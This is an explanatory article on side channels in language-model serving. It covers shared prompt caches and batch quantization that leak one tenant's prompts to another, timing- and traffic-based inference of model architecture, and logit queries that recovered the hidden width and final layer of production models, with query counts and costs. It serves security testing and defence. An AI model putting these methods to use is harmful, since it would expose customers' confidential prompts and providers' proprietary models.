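# Side channels in language model serving, between unbounded consumption and information disclosure

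## What a model server shares and what it must keep secret

An online language model runs on hardware that many customers use at the same time. Each customer sends a prompt, and the server returns the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Sharing keeps the price down because a graphics processor (GPU) that handles one customer at a time is partly idle. But sharing also means that one customer's work can change how quickly another gets an answer, and anyone who times the answers can measure the delay.

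Suppose a law firm sends a service a draft contract, several pages long, followed by a question. A minute later a competitor who has got hold of the draft sends the same pages with a different question. If the server has kept its intermediate results for those pages, it skips that part of the work, and the competitor gets an answer sooner than usual. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this gap on an NVIDIA A100 GPU running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed the opening from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused stored results. The competitor has not seen the firm's request, but can infer that someone recently sent that contract. (Addagada read the times from counters inside the server. A real customer would also have to see through the jitter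 of the network.)

### The path of a request

A gateway receives each request and passes the prompt to one of the machines that hold a copy of the model, where the request joins a queue. The server works in steps. In each step it passes a batch of tokens through the model, and these tokens usually belong to several tenants, the customers whose requests run on the same system. When a step ends, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones can join, a technique called continuous batching. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating model servers, credits the idea to a system named Orca and lists vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, among its adopters. Batching reduces cost because the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory in each step, and it loads them once per layer however many tokens the batch holds (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026, *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference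 Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*).

Once in the batch, a request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens in parallel, and stores a set of vectors called keys and values for each token, which later tokens will need. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading all the stored keys and values for each new token. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time waiting for memory reads. The server streams each token to the customer as it is produced, so the customer can measure the time to first token, which includes the wait in the queue and the prefill, and the gaps between the tokens after that.

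The time to first token and the gap between tokens both depend on the other requests the server is handling. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) writes the time to first token as the sum of the gateway's delay, the remainder of the step under way when the request arrived, the steps it waited through and the steps it took part in. Each step lasts as long as the whole batch needs. Ramani and Tantawi approximate that duration as T(X) = α + Xδ, where X is the number of active requests, α is the fixed overhead of a step and δ is the average time each additional request adds. For a single request with a prompt of n tokens, the k-th token of the answer adds β + γ(n + k), where β is the time to compute one token and γ is the time to read one stored token from memory. They built the model to decide how many servers to run, and on an H100 GPU under light to moderate load it predicted the average gap between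 tokens to within about 5 percent for one language model and 8 percent for another. A customer who times the gaps in their own answer is therefore partly measuring X, and so how many other requests are in the batch.

### Where tenants meet

The case of the contract arises from prompt caching. The server keeps a prompt's keys and values after the answer is complete and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that providers describe retention times from five minutes to 24 hours.

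*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found seven where one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's. Providers have since limited cache sharing to a single account, such as a company or a workspace, but an account can still contain many people who should not see each other's prompts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a reseller that forwards its users' requests to other providers under its own credentials. At OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, it found cache sharing between customers who used OpenRouter's default mode, but not between accounts that connected directly. At OpenAI, only 4.8 percent of the test requests sent through OpenRouter showed this sharing.

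A less obvious way for requests to affect each other is through the batch. Ordinarily the tokens in a batch pass through the same weights side by side, and the arithmetic for one request does not use another's numbers. But many servers save memory and time by rounding the model's intermediate values to a coarser scale, a technique called quantization, and a few configurations set one scale for the entire batch from its largest and smallest values. One request's prompt then changes the rounding, and with it the token probabilities, for every other request in the batch. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this effect to recover a victim's tokens with 99.6 to 100 percent accuracy. Their batch held only two requests, which is much simpler than production, but the vulnerable setting is the default in one of vLLM's 8-bit modes. Using a separate scale for each token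 removes the leak.

Tenants also compete for the GPU. When the opening of one request is already cached, that request skips part of its prefill, and every request queued behind it starts sooner. On an idle L40S GPU, Sun and Xiao (in *Where the Savings Go*) saw all 16 requests behind a 1,024-token cache hit finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An observer could therefore detect the hit through requests that never contained the cached text. Tenants share GPU memory too, and *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that the time per output token tracks how much of it all users together occupy.

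Large commercial services seem to blur these effects. For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent prompts of 98,000 tokens or more to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini interfaces and used short requests to try to detect the extra load. An observer who timed one short request could have guessed whether the load was present with at most about 52% accuracy, which is within measurement noise. That result covers three models over runs of a day or more. A company that serves its customers from one or two GPUs may not have the same protection.

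An ordinary processor, called the host, runs the loop that feeds batches to the GPU. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes requests that cause the operating system to keep interrupting this loop, and each interruption delays every tenant in the batch. The paper treats this as an availability problem, but other tenants can also notice the delays that one tenant causes.

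The server sends its answer over a network link, where encryption hides the text but not necessarily the number, size and timing of the packets, which can depend on the content. In speculative decoding, for example, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together, so passages that are easy to guess come out in larger bursts than hard ones. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites work that used such patterns to identify users' queries with over 90 percent accuracy.

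### Three kinds of secret

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Stealing them harms the developer, because someone with a copy can run the model without paying or following any restrictions the developer put on its use, and a later patch can't undo the theft.

Architecture is the model's design: its type, the number and width of its layers, its attention scheme, and its experts, if it has sub-networks that each handle only some tokens. If these details leak, the developer loses a trade secret and a rival or an attacker gains a head start. In their audit, Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had a cache that could reuse the shared opening of prompts with different endings. Such reuse requires each token to depend on earlier tokens and never on later ones, which is the defining trait of a decoder-only model. The cache was therefore evidence of a design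 choice that OpenAI had not made public, though the disclosure did no clear harm to customers.

Leaks of other users' prompts and answers harm the customers and anyone whose details they typed in, including some people who will never have heard of the service. Addagada considers form-like prompts the dangerous case, for instance a bank's "show transactions for this account in this month", where an outsider can know every word except the account number. Businesses are exposed as well, since the long instructions they reuse at the top of their prompts often contain internal policy.

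Some deployments have fewer secrets to protect. If a company serves an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen unchanged, anyone can download the weights and see the architecture, so only the prompts and answers remain secret. It helps to establish which secrets a deployment has before testing starts.

### Side channel and output channel

A side channel is a way of learning a secret from a by-product of computation, such as time, cache state or power use, rather than from the answer itself. For example, a diner whose stew arrives one minute after she orders it can tell that the kitchen had a pot ready. The output channel is the text, token probabilities and error messages that the service returns on purpose. The diner would learn the same fact from the output channel if she read "made this morning" on the menu.

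Model servers often leak whether a prompt was cached, either through response times or through a field in the response. Some providers return a field called cached_tokens, which counts the prompt tokens that came from the cache. In Fahey's tests of Groq through OpenRouter, the difference in response times missed his strict threshold for significance, yet the field showed cache hits on another user's prompts 100 percent of the time. At Fireworks, only the timing revealed that users shared a cache. A tester who checks only one channel can therefore miss a leak through the other. A provider can easily remove the field, but evening out response times makes some customers wait longer.

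The quantization leak is hard to classify because the attacker reads token probabilities, which the service returns on purpose, but the secret lies in an unintended disturbance in them. Foerster and colleagues call it a side channel. That seems right about the cause, although withholding the probabilities would also remove the measurement that their attack on language models relies on.

### Four observers

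What leaks in practice depends on who is watching and from where.

| Observer | What they can measure | Must they send queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying API customer | Time to first token and gaps between tokens in their own answers, plus everything the service returns to them | Yes, every measurement costs at least one request |
| Listener on the network | Size, number and timing of encrypted packets in other people's sessions | No, though sending known prompts beforehand helps them learn the patterns |
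| Co-tenant running code on the same hardware | State of shared processor caches, competition for memory and for the GPU | Not necessarily, other people's requests keep the model running |
| Someone with physical access | Power draw, electromagnetic emissions, signals between chips | Not necessarily, but chosen inputs make the signals easier to interpret |

Besides using the model, the co-tenant rents part of the machine that serves it, for example as another client of the same cloud company, and runs their own programs there. Security researchers have long studied this position. Addagada cites FLUSH+RELOAD, a 2014 technique for spying through a processor cache that two programs share. A company that doesn't share its machines can largely ignore this risk, but one that rents space in a public cloud has to ask its host about it.

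Only an attacker who is a paying customer depends entirely on the service answering their requests. Their query budget is the number of requests they can make before cost, a quota or detection stops them. A tighter quota does not stop someone in a café from recording another person's traffic.

### Unlimited use or disclosure

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and two of them are relevant here. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is the risk that users can run excessive, uncontrolled inference. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* is the risk that confidential, personal or proprietary data reaches someone not entitled to it. The 2025 list puts side channels that expose weights and architecture under Unbounded Consumption, even though they cause a disclosure. OWASP (2026) published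 a newer edition in August that keeps both categories, with disclosure second and unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Filing a leak under consumption makes some sense, because many leaks yield little at a time and a customer who cannot send many queries cannot collect much. In Addagada's arithmetic for the bank's form, someone who wants to discover an unknown eight-digit account number has up to 100 million values to try, which an ordinary quota makes hopeless. But someone who already has a number and wants to know whether it recently passed through the server needs, in principle, only one request, which no usable quota prevents. The cache and its settings are the same in both cases. Whoever receives the finding has to decide whether a rate limit fixes the leak or only delays it. That depends on whether the fault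 in a leak that needs many queries is the unlimited use or the disclosure, which the OWASP list does not specify.

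## What response times reveal about a model's design

A customer who times a model's API responses can learn something about its architecture but almost nothing about its weights. A dense layer multiplies a list of m numbers by an m × n table of weights and returns n sums. This takes m × n multiplications whatever the weights are, and a chip normally takes as long to multiply by 0.3 as by −7.1. Widening a layer or adding another therefore means more work, but changing every weight while keeping the model's shape doesn't change the time.

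Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, used response times to attack image classifiers running on ordinary processors. They found that a dense layer's running time rises linearly with the product of its input and output sizes (m × n), and a whole network's with its number of layers. They timed networks of known depth, fitted a regression, and used it to estimate the target's depth from its running time. This narrowed the search for a matching architecture, but they still had to search through architectures of that depth and train candidates to imitate the target's answers. That training brought the copies within 5 percent of the target's test accuracy. The attacker also needed the same processor as the target.

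For a language model, the gaps between tokens give an estimate for decode, and the time to first token gives one for prefill.

### The floor on decode time

A decode step can't finish before the memory has delivered every weight that the model uses for the token, which gives a lower limit:

decode time per token ≥ (active parameters × bytes per parameter) / memory bandwidth

Active parameters are the weights used to compute one token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, a router picks a few experts for each token, so the active share can be small. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them per token.

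The weights of a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 70 gigabytes. An H100 GPU can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so eight of them can together read 26.8 terabytes a second and need about 2.6 milliseconds to read all the weights once. If this server runs the model once per token, it can't produce more than about 380 tokens a second for one customer, however good its software is.

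The same 2.6 milliseconds fits many other models. A dense model with 140 billion parameters at 4 bits also fills 70 gigabytes, and so does one with 35 billion at 16 bits. A mixture of experts with 70 billion active parameters at 8 bits has the same floor too, whether it holds 200 billion parameters in total or 2 trillion. (For the mixture, this is the floor when a request runs alone. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts, and the GPUs have to load more of them.)

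A model's output speed puts an upper limit on its size, because the GPUs have to read the active parameters each time the model runs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Opus 5 outputs 52.8 tokens a second, or one every 18.9 milliseconds. If Anthropic used eight H100s and ran the model once for each token, the GPUs could have read at most 507 gigabytes in that time. That allows up to 507 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, or twice as many at 4 bits. The model could also be a tenth of that size, with most of the 18.9 milliseconds taken up by something else. Outsiders don't know the hardware either, and a larger server would raise the limit.

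Other factors also distort estimates of a model's size from response times, though not all in the same direction. Larger batches make a model look bigger than it is because each additional request lengthens the generation step, so a measurement taken at a busy hour gives a higher upper bound on its size than one taken at night.

Parallelism, the way a server divides a model among its GPUs, can matter even more. The 2.6 milliseconds assumes that the server splits every layer across all eight GPUs, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. If it instead gives each GPU an eighth of the layers, a token has to pass through the GPUs one after another, and the minimum time per token rises to 21 milliseconds for the same model and chips. Splitting every layer adds some delay of its own, because the GPUs must constantly exchange results. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*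 identifies network latency, along with memory bandwidth, as a limit on fast decoding.

Speculative decoding has the opposite effect. When the main model confirms several guessed tokens in one pass, the floor applies to each pass rather than each token. The research institute Epoch AI says the technique can double the speed of a large model. In that case, an observer who didn't know the server used it would set the ceiling at half its proper value.

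Queueing mostly affects the time to first token, and so the second estimate.

### The time to read a prompt

In prefill, the bottleneck is arithmetic instead of memory. Each active weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token. Epoch AI uses the same rule of thumb for estimating training compute: a pass through the model takes about twice as many operations as there are connections, counting only the active experts. That gives:

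prefill time per token ≈ (2 × active parameters) / achieved operations per second

An H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Servers don't reach the peak, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of it. Eight H100s then perform about 3,165 trillion operations a second. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion operations per token, so one token takes about 0.044 milliseconds, 16 tokens take 0.7 milliseconds, and 1,000 tokens take 44 milliseconds.

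The 0.7 milliseconds for 16 tokens is the time they add to a prompt that is already longer than roughly 120 tokens. Only above that length does arithmetic become the bottleneck. The figure is also about what a server saves when it skips 16 tokens of a long prompt because their results are in the cache. A 16-token prompt on its own takes at least 5.2 milliseconds, because the GPUs still have to read the whole model, which fills 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

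The simple formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones in attention, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the length at which this work exceeds all the rest of the computation. For Llama 3 70B, that length is about 31,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the comparisons add only a few percent, so the simple formula is good enough.

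A customer who measured both prefill and decode could separate a model's size from its precision if the hardware were known and the server always calculated in 16 bits, because the prefill formula doesn't include the bytes per parameter. But an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so precision can affect prefill time too. Providers can also run the two phases on different machines.

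### What long prompts have given away

Ellis and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to recover a design through an ordinary API. Their attack, NightVision, sends very long prompts and asks for a single token in return, so that prefill takes up nearly all of the response time. It models that time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where ℓ is the length of the prompt, L the number of layers and d their width (the "hidden dimension"). The constants β and α come from timing open models whose designs are public. Timing can only give the product L × d, because a deep, narrow model takes as long as a shallow, wide one. NightVision therefore estimates d from the log-probability that the service returns with each token, which belongs to the output channel, and divides it out. A provider that withholds log-probabilities blocks this route to the width, and with it the depth estimate. For the parameter count,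 the attack assumes that the target is built like a Llama model and fills in the remaining dimensions from that.

Given an accurate width, the estimates of depth and parameter count for open models with at least 3 billion parameters were off by about 53 percent on average. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an error of that size means an estimate near 4 billion or 12 billion. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were within about 16 percent for depth and 14 percent for parameter count. Below 3 billion parameters, the error was often over 100 percent, probably because prefill no longer dominated the response time.

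This is a weak result for depth. Most open models of this size have between 28 and 40 layers. Guessing 32 for every test model in the paper's list with at least 3 billion parameters would have given an average error of about 17 percent, without any timing. Timing might do better than guessing on a model with an unusual shape, but testing it on conventional models can't show that.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Each model ran on a single H100 and answered one request at a time, with 100 trials at each prompt length. Ellis and colleagues transferred their calibration between A100 and H200 GPUs with little loss, but they didn't test varied serving setups. Even in the laboratory, one model family, Qwen3.5, needed its own calibration. Most of its layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, growing in proportion to prompt length, so estimates based on its response times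 give too few layers.

That failure suggests measuring how attention scales with prompt length, which timing can detect. If a provider doubles the number of GPUs, response times fall at every prompt length, but the plot of time against prompt length keeps its shape, whether straight or curved. An outsider should therefore learn more from the plot's shape than from its height.

Epoch AI measured this shape for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, using prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens with reasoning turned off. It fitted the curve α + βx + γx² to the time to first token, where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens and γ measures how much the curve bends. It found γ of about 8.0 for Terra, 10.4 for Sol, and −0.2 for Sonnet, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another 10,000 tokens added 0.071 seconds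 to Terra's response time at a length of 100,000 tokens and 0.216 seconds at a length of a million. For Sonnet, the fitted increase was 0.129 seconds at either length.

Epoch infers that full attention, where every token attends to the entire context, makes up a much smaller part of the work in Claude than in GPT. The evidence is good for Sonnet, but the Opus measurements were so noisy that one 95 percent interval for γ ran from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes the estimate for Terra. A server that put more GPUs to work on longer prompts could also flatten the curve, so the inference isn't certain even for Sonnet. Still, a customer can apparently detect a design choice through a commercial API, and sometimes a change in it. For example, the bend for GPT-6.1 Sol was 59 percent smaller than for GPT-6 Sol.

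An absolute time reveals little about a model's size unless the hardware is known. On the same curve, Sonnet took about 0.013 milliseconds for each additional token. That would imply about 20 billion active parameters on the eight H100s of the worked example, running at 40 percent of peak, but about 100 billion on hardware five times as fast.

### Recognizing a model instead of measuring it

Identifying a model is easier for an observer who already has a list of candidates, because this doesn't require knowing why the models stream differently. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten open models and recorded the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets that carried the answers. A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified the model with 97.7 percent balanced accuracy, compared with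 10 percent for guessing.

The experiment ran all ten candidate models on one server and assumed that the true model was among them and that the observer had recordings of each. The same model might produce quite different response times on another provider's hardware. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) identified 90 designs without error under matching conditions, but with only 75 percent accuracy across different GPUs. It used much richer data, the names and running times of individual GPU operations, which come from a profiling tool and never from an API.

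The names of the operations probably helped a lot. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) had to infer each operation's type from its duration and the amount of data it moved, and they got about 30 percent wrong. They made fewer errors when they also considered which layers usually follow one another. If single operations are this hard to identify from their individual durations, they must be even harder to identify from their total duration.

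### When the values do change the time

Some hardware and some speed-ups break the rule that a layer's time doesn't depend on its numbers.

Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, or save memory traffic by not storing zeros. Suppose a unit in the network computes wx + b and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. An observer can raise the input x gradually until the work increases, which happens around wx = −b, and so learn the ratio of the weight w to the constant b. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed that an accelerator's memory traffic can leak weight values in this way. That attack requires watching the memory directly, which an API customer can't do. In the sparse mode of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the amount of work doesn't vary with the input, because the mode drops two of every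 four weights in a pattern fixed before the model runs.

A GPU also lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. Switching more bits takes more power, so multiplying random numbers can take longer than multiplying zeros. *Hertzbleed* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same effect in ordinary processors to extract cryptographic keys through remote timing. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Malan and colleagues that used changes in clock speed to fingerprint neural network inference services on edge devices. Identifying a service takes far less information than recovering its model's weights, which number in the billions for a language model.

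Early exit and expert routing mainly expose the text being processed. A model with early exit stops after fewer layers once an intermediate result is confident enough, so easy inputs get faster answers. In a mixture of experts, if many tokens in a batch go to the same expert, the GPU that holds it finishes late and the others have to wait. The delay depends on the router's learned weights as well as the text, but a busy server mixes tokens from many customers, and an outsider sees only their combined effect. Speculative decoding is a more practical concern for companies that serve language models, because it is common and its speed depends on how predictable the answer is. Pouryousef and colleagues cite Carlini and Nasr, who showed that a remote observer can measure timing differences caused by such optimizations.

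A tester should therefore ask which of these features a deployment uses before concluding that its timing can't expose weights or prompts.

### Guesses at the size of closed models

Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders have tried to estimate them from speed and price. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, based on its output speed of about 60 tokens a second, its price of $15 per million output tokens, and how little it slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. Epoch estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

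Both numbers are close to the ceilings given by the decode formula. With 8-bit weights on eight H100s, the ceiling is 447 billion active parameters at 60 tokens a second, and 268 to 179 billion at 100 to 150 tokens a second. This agreement doesn't confirm either number, because a different guess about the precision or the number of GPUs would move the ceilings by a factor of two or more. Epoch calls its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain".

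Price narrows the range of possible model sizes a little, because a provider is unlikely to sell below cost for long, but the profit margin is also secret. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a forum post, proposes 650 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, whereas most open models have about 50 billion. It calculates that Anthropic's prices would still leave a gross margin of more than 80 percent. If prices are compatible with a model that large, they rule out few sizes.

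OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed any of these figures, so their accuracy is unknown. The best available test is on open models, where Ellis and colleagues' estimates were off by about half with a calibrated server and no other customers. Estimates for a closed model on unknown hardware probably need wider margins of error.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to obscure factual questions rather than from timing. It compares the model's score with those of open models of known size, on the theory that a model has to store such facts in its weights. For GPT-5.5, it estimates about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. In a mixture of experts, the score follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, while decode speed depends mainly on the active number. A timing estimate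 of 200 billion and a knowledge estimate of several trillion could therefore both be right for the same model.

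## How many queries disclosure takes, and what a limit does

Each request gives an observer one noisy measurement from which to estimate a secret that affects response times. This links OWASP's risks of unbounded consumption and information disclosure, because unlimited use lets the observer collect enough measurements to learn the secret. The number needed depends on how much the secret changes the response time compared with other sources of variation.

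### Telling two response times apart

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a server answers one kind of prompt sooner than another. They time n prompts of each kind and compare the averages. The number they need is roughly

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ² per group

where Δ is the gap between the true averages and σ is the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the times within a group. The z terms set the tolerance for mistakes. If the tester accepts a 1 percent chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, z₁ is 2.33, and if they want a 90 percent chance of catching one that does, z₂ is 1.28. (The value of z₁ is for a one-sided test, which is appropriate when the tester knows which prompts ought to be faster.)

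The eight-GPU server in the worked example on prefill saves 0.7 milliseconds when it skips 16 tokens of a long prompt and 44 milliseconds when it skips 1,000. With 20 milliseconds of noise, detecting the smaller gap takes about 21,000 measurements per group, while detecting the larger one takes about 6. A quota of 1,000 requests a day prevents a user from detecting the smaller gap within a day, but not the larger one, which takes about a dozen requests in total. No provider could sell a service with a quota below that.

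An intermediate quota hides small timing gaps but not large ones. Someone who can send 1,000 requests in total can detect gaps down to about 4.6 milliseconds, the time this server needs to read about 100 tokens. To hide gaps ten times as large, the provider would have to cut the quota by a factor of 100, to ten requests.

Most quotas limit requests per day rather than in total, so they stop a test only if the secret expires before the test finishes. A model's depth doesn't change while the model is on sale, so an observer making 1,000 requests a day could measure a 0.7-millisecond effect of depth in six weeks. By contrast, cached prompts expire within a day with most providers.

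When an observer tests whether a prompt is cached, their own request puts the text into the cache, so repeats can be fast even if no one else ever sent it. An outsider therefore gets only one clean measurement per guess, whatever the quota. They can learn the normal uncached time beforehand by sending random text. If they then accept a 1 percent rate of false alarms, a single request detects a 44-millisecond gap about 45 percent of the time. The gap for the law firm's contract was 117 milliseconds, nearly six times the assumed noise, so one request is enough to detect it.

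### Why real response times need a different test

The formula assumes independent measurements whose averages follow a normal distribution. Response times from a busy server often don't behave like that.

A few requests stall for seconds. One five-second stall in a group of 1,000 raises the average by 5 milliseconds, seven times the small gap in the example. A rank test avoids this by sorting the times of both groups together and checking whether one group tends to come earlier. The stall then counts only as the slowest measurement, however slow it was.

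Load also changes over the day. A tester who times all the prompts of one kind in the morning and all those of the other kind in the afternoon may mistake a change in load for a difference between the prompts. Mixing the two kinds in random order exposes both to the same conditions.

Routing makes cached text harder to detect, because only one of the machines behind the gateway may hold it. If one request in twenty reaches that machine, which is close to the 4.8 percent that Fahey found at OpenAI through OpenRouter, the average gap shrinks from 44 milliseconds to 2.2 and the formula gives about 2,150 measurements per group. But each hit is still 44 milliseconds faster, and the hits cluster among the fastest times, so a test that compares those times can find them with fewer measurements.

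*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for data like this that compares quantiles (the time that the fastest 10 percent stay under, the fastest 20 percent, and so on) instead of averages. The test also estimates how long one measurement influences later ones and resamples the data in blocks of that length. Without such a correction, the older tools in the paper's comparison reported too many leaks when successive measurements were positively correlated. One of those tools had flagged a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that nobody could find in the code. SILENT found no leak in the same data and estimated that detecting a difference of the reported size would have taken 13.4 million measurements.

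The tester also tells SILENT how small a gap must be to be ignored. Without this threshold, a test with enough measurements would eventually report a difference too small to exploit, because any two systems differ slightly.

Dunsche and colleagues also measured how much the observer's position matters. They built a web server that hashed a password only if the username existed, so its response time revealed who had an account. They detected the leak with about 1,200 measurements from the local network and about 7,000 over a nearby internet connection. Between continents, 10,000 measurements were too few to estimate the difference in response time. Using the difference measured locally, they calculated that detection would take 396,562 measurements. A tester who finds nothing from another continent has therefore learned little about what a customer in the same data centre could find.

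Planned sample sizes tend to be too small, so it's safer to treat them as minimums. SILENT estimated that 785 measurements would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a known leak in an encryption scheme called Kyber, but the actual detection rate was 69 percent.

### Stealing weights one measurement at a time

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.12 × 10¹² bits. If the timing of every answer revealed 10 useful bits about the weights, an attacker would need about 1.1 × 10¹¹ queries to recover them all. At 100 queries a second, that would take about 35 years.

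Ten bits per measurement is a generous estimate. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a measurement with 20 milliseconds of noise carries 10 bits only if the secret makes response times vary about a thousand times as widely as the noise does, or about 20 seconds. The weights in an ordinary dense layer don't affect the response time at all, so each measurement reveals zero bits about them, or close to it.

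The 35 years depend on several other assumptions, and some of them favour the defender:

- The attacker wants the whole model at full precision. A 4-bit version has a quarter as many bits and would take 9 years. A small fine-tuning add-on with 20 million weights would take less than four days.
- One answer gives one measurement. A long streamed answer contains hundreds of gaps between tokens, and each could carry something if the weights affected it.
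- The attacker has a single stream of 100 queries a second. With a thousand such streams, 35 years becomes 13 days.

The bit count indicates how much information would have to leak before anyone needed to worry, but a provider shouldn't rely on the 35-year figure alone. The bound also covers only recovery of the weights, not distillation, which copies a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers.

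### What token scores gave away

The output channel used to reveal much more. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Its final layer computes the logits from the hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers whose length is the model's width.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two has two weights for each token in its final layer. A token's score is its first weight times the first hidden number, plus its second weight times the second.

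| Token | Weights | Score, prompt 1 (hidden state 1, 2) | Score, prompt 2 (hidden state 3, 1) | Score, prompt 3 (hidden state 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A customer sees the scores but not the weights or the hidden states. The scores for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. Every other column is also a weighted sum of the first two, because two hidden numbers can vary in only two independent ways. Given the scores of A and B for a new prompt, the customer can work out that sum and predict C, D and E without querying the model for them. The table's rank is the largest number of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others, and here it equals the width.

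With a real model, the customer keeps adding columns until they provide no new information. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, show this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. However many more columns they collected, only about 2,048 independent ones could be distinguished from rounding error. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

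The same table also partly reveals the final layer. In the toy case, the first two columns can replace the true weights, since with suitable hidden states they produce exactly the same scores. But infinitely many other pairs of columns would also work, and the customer can't tell which pair the developer trained. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover the layer "up to symmetries", meaning up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix.

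No commercial API the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. A large bias could lift unlikely tokens into the top five, revealing their log-probabilities, and the customer could then subtract the bias. The most precise version of the attack recovered about four scores per query, each to 23 bits, for a total of about 92 bits. The timing bound, a generous estimate, was 10 bits per query.

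OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed the widths:

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | correct, but withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
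| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | correct, but withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting ada's whole final layer took fewer than 20 million queries, or a little over two days at 100 queries a second. But the final layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and no obvious way to extract the layers below it, because the functions between them aren't linear.

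Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000, and found that the number of independent columns stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters. OpenAI asked Carlini's team not to publish the true width, so the public can't check the guess.

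The two teams disagreed about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues recommended no change. They argued that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the layer or improve its own model, and that the leak benefits customers. The space in which a model's outputs lie works as a signature, so a customer could notice when a provider had silently replaced or retrained the model. Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to the affected providers, and OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

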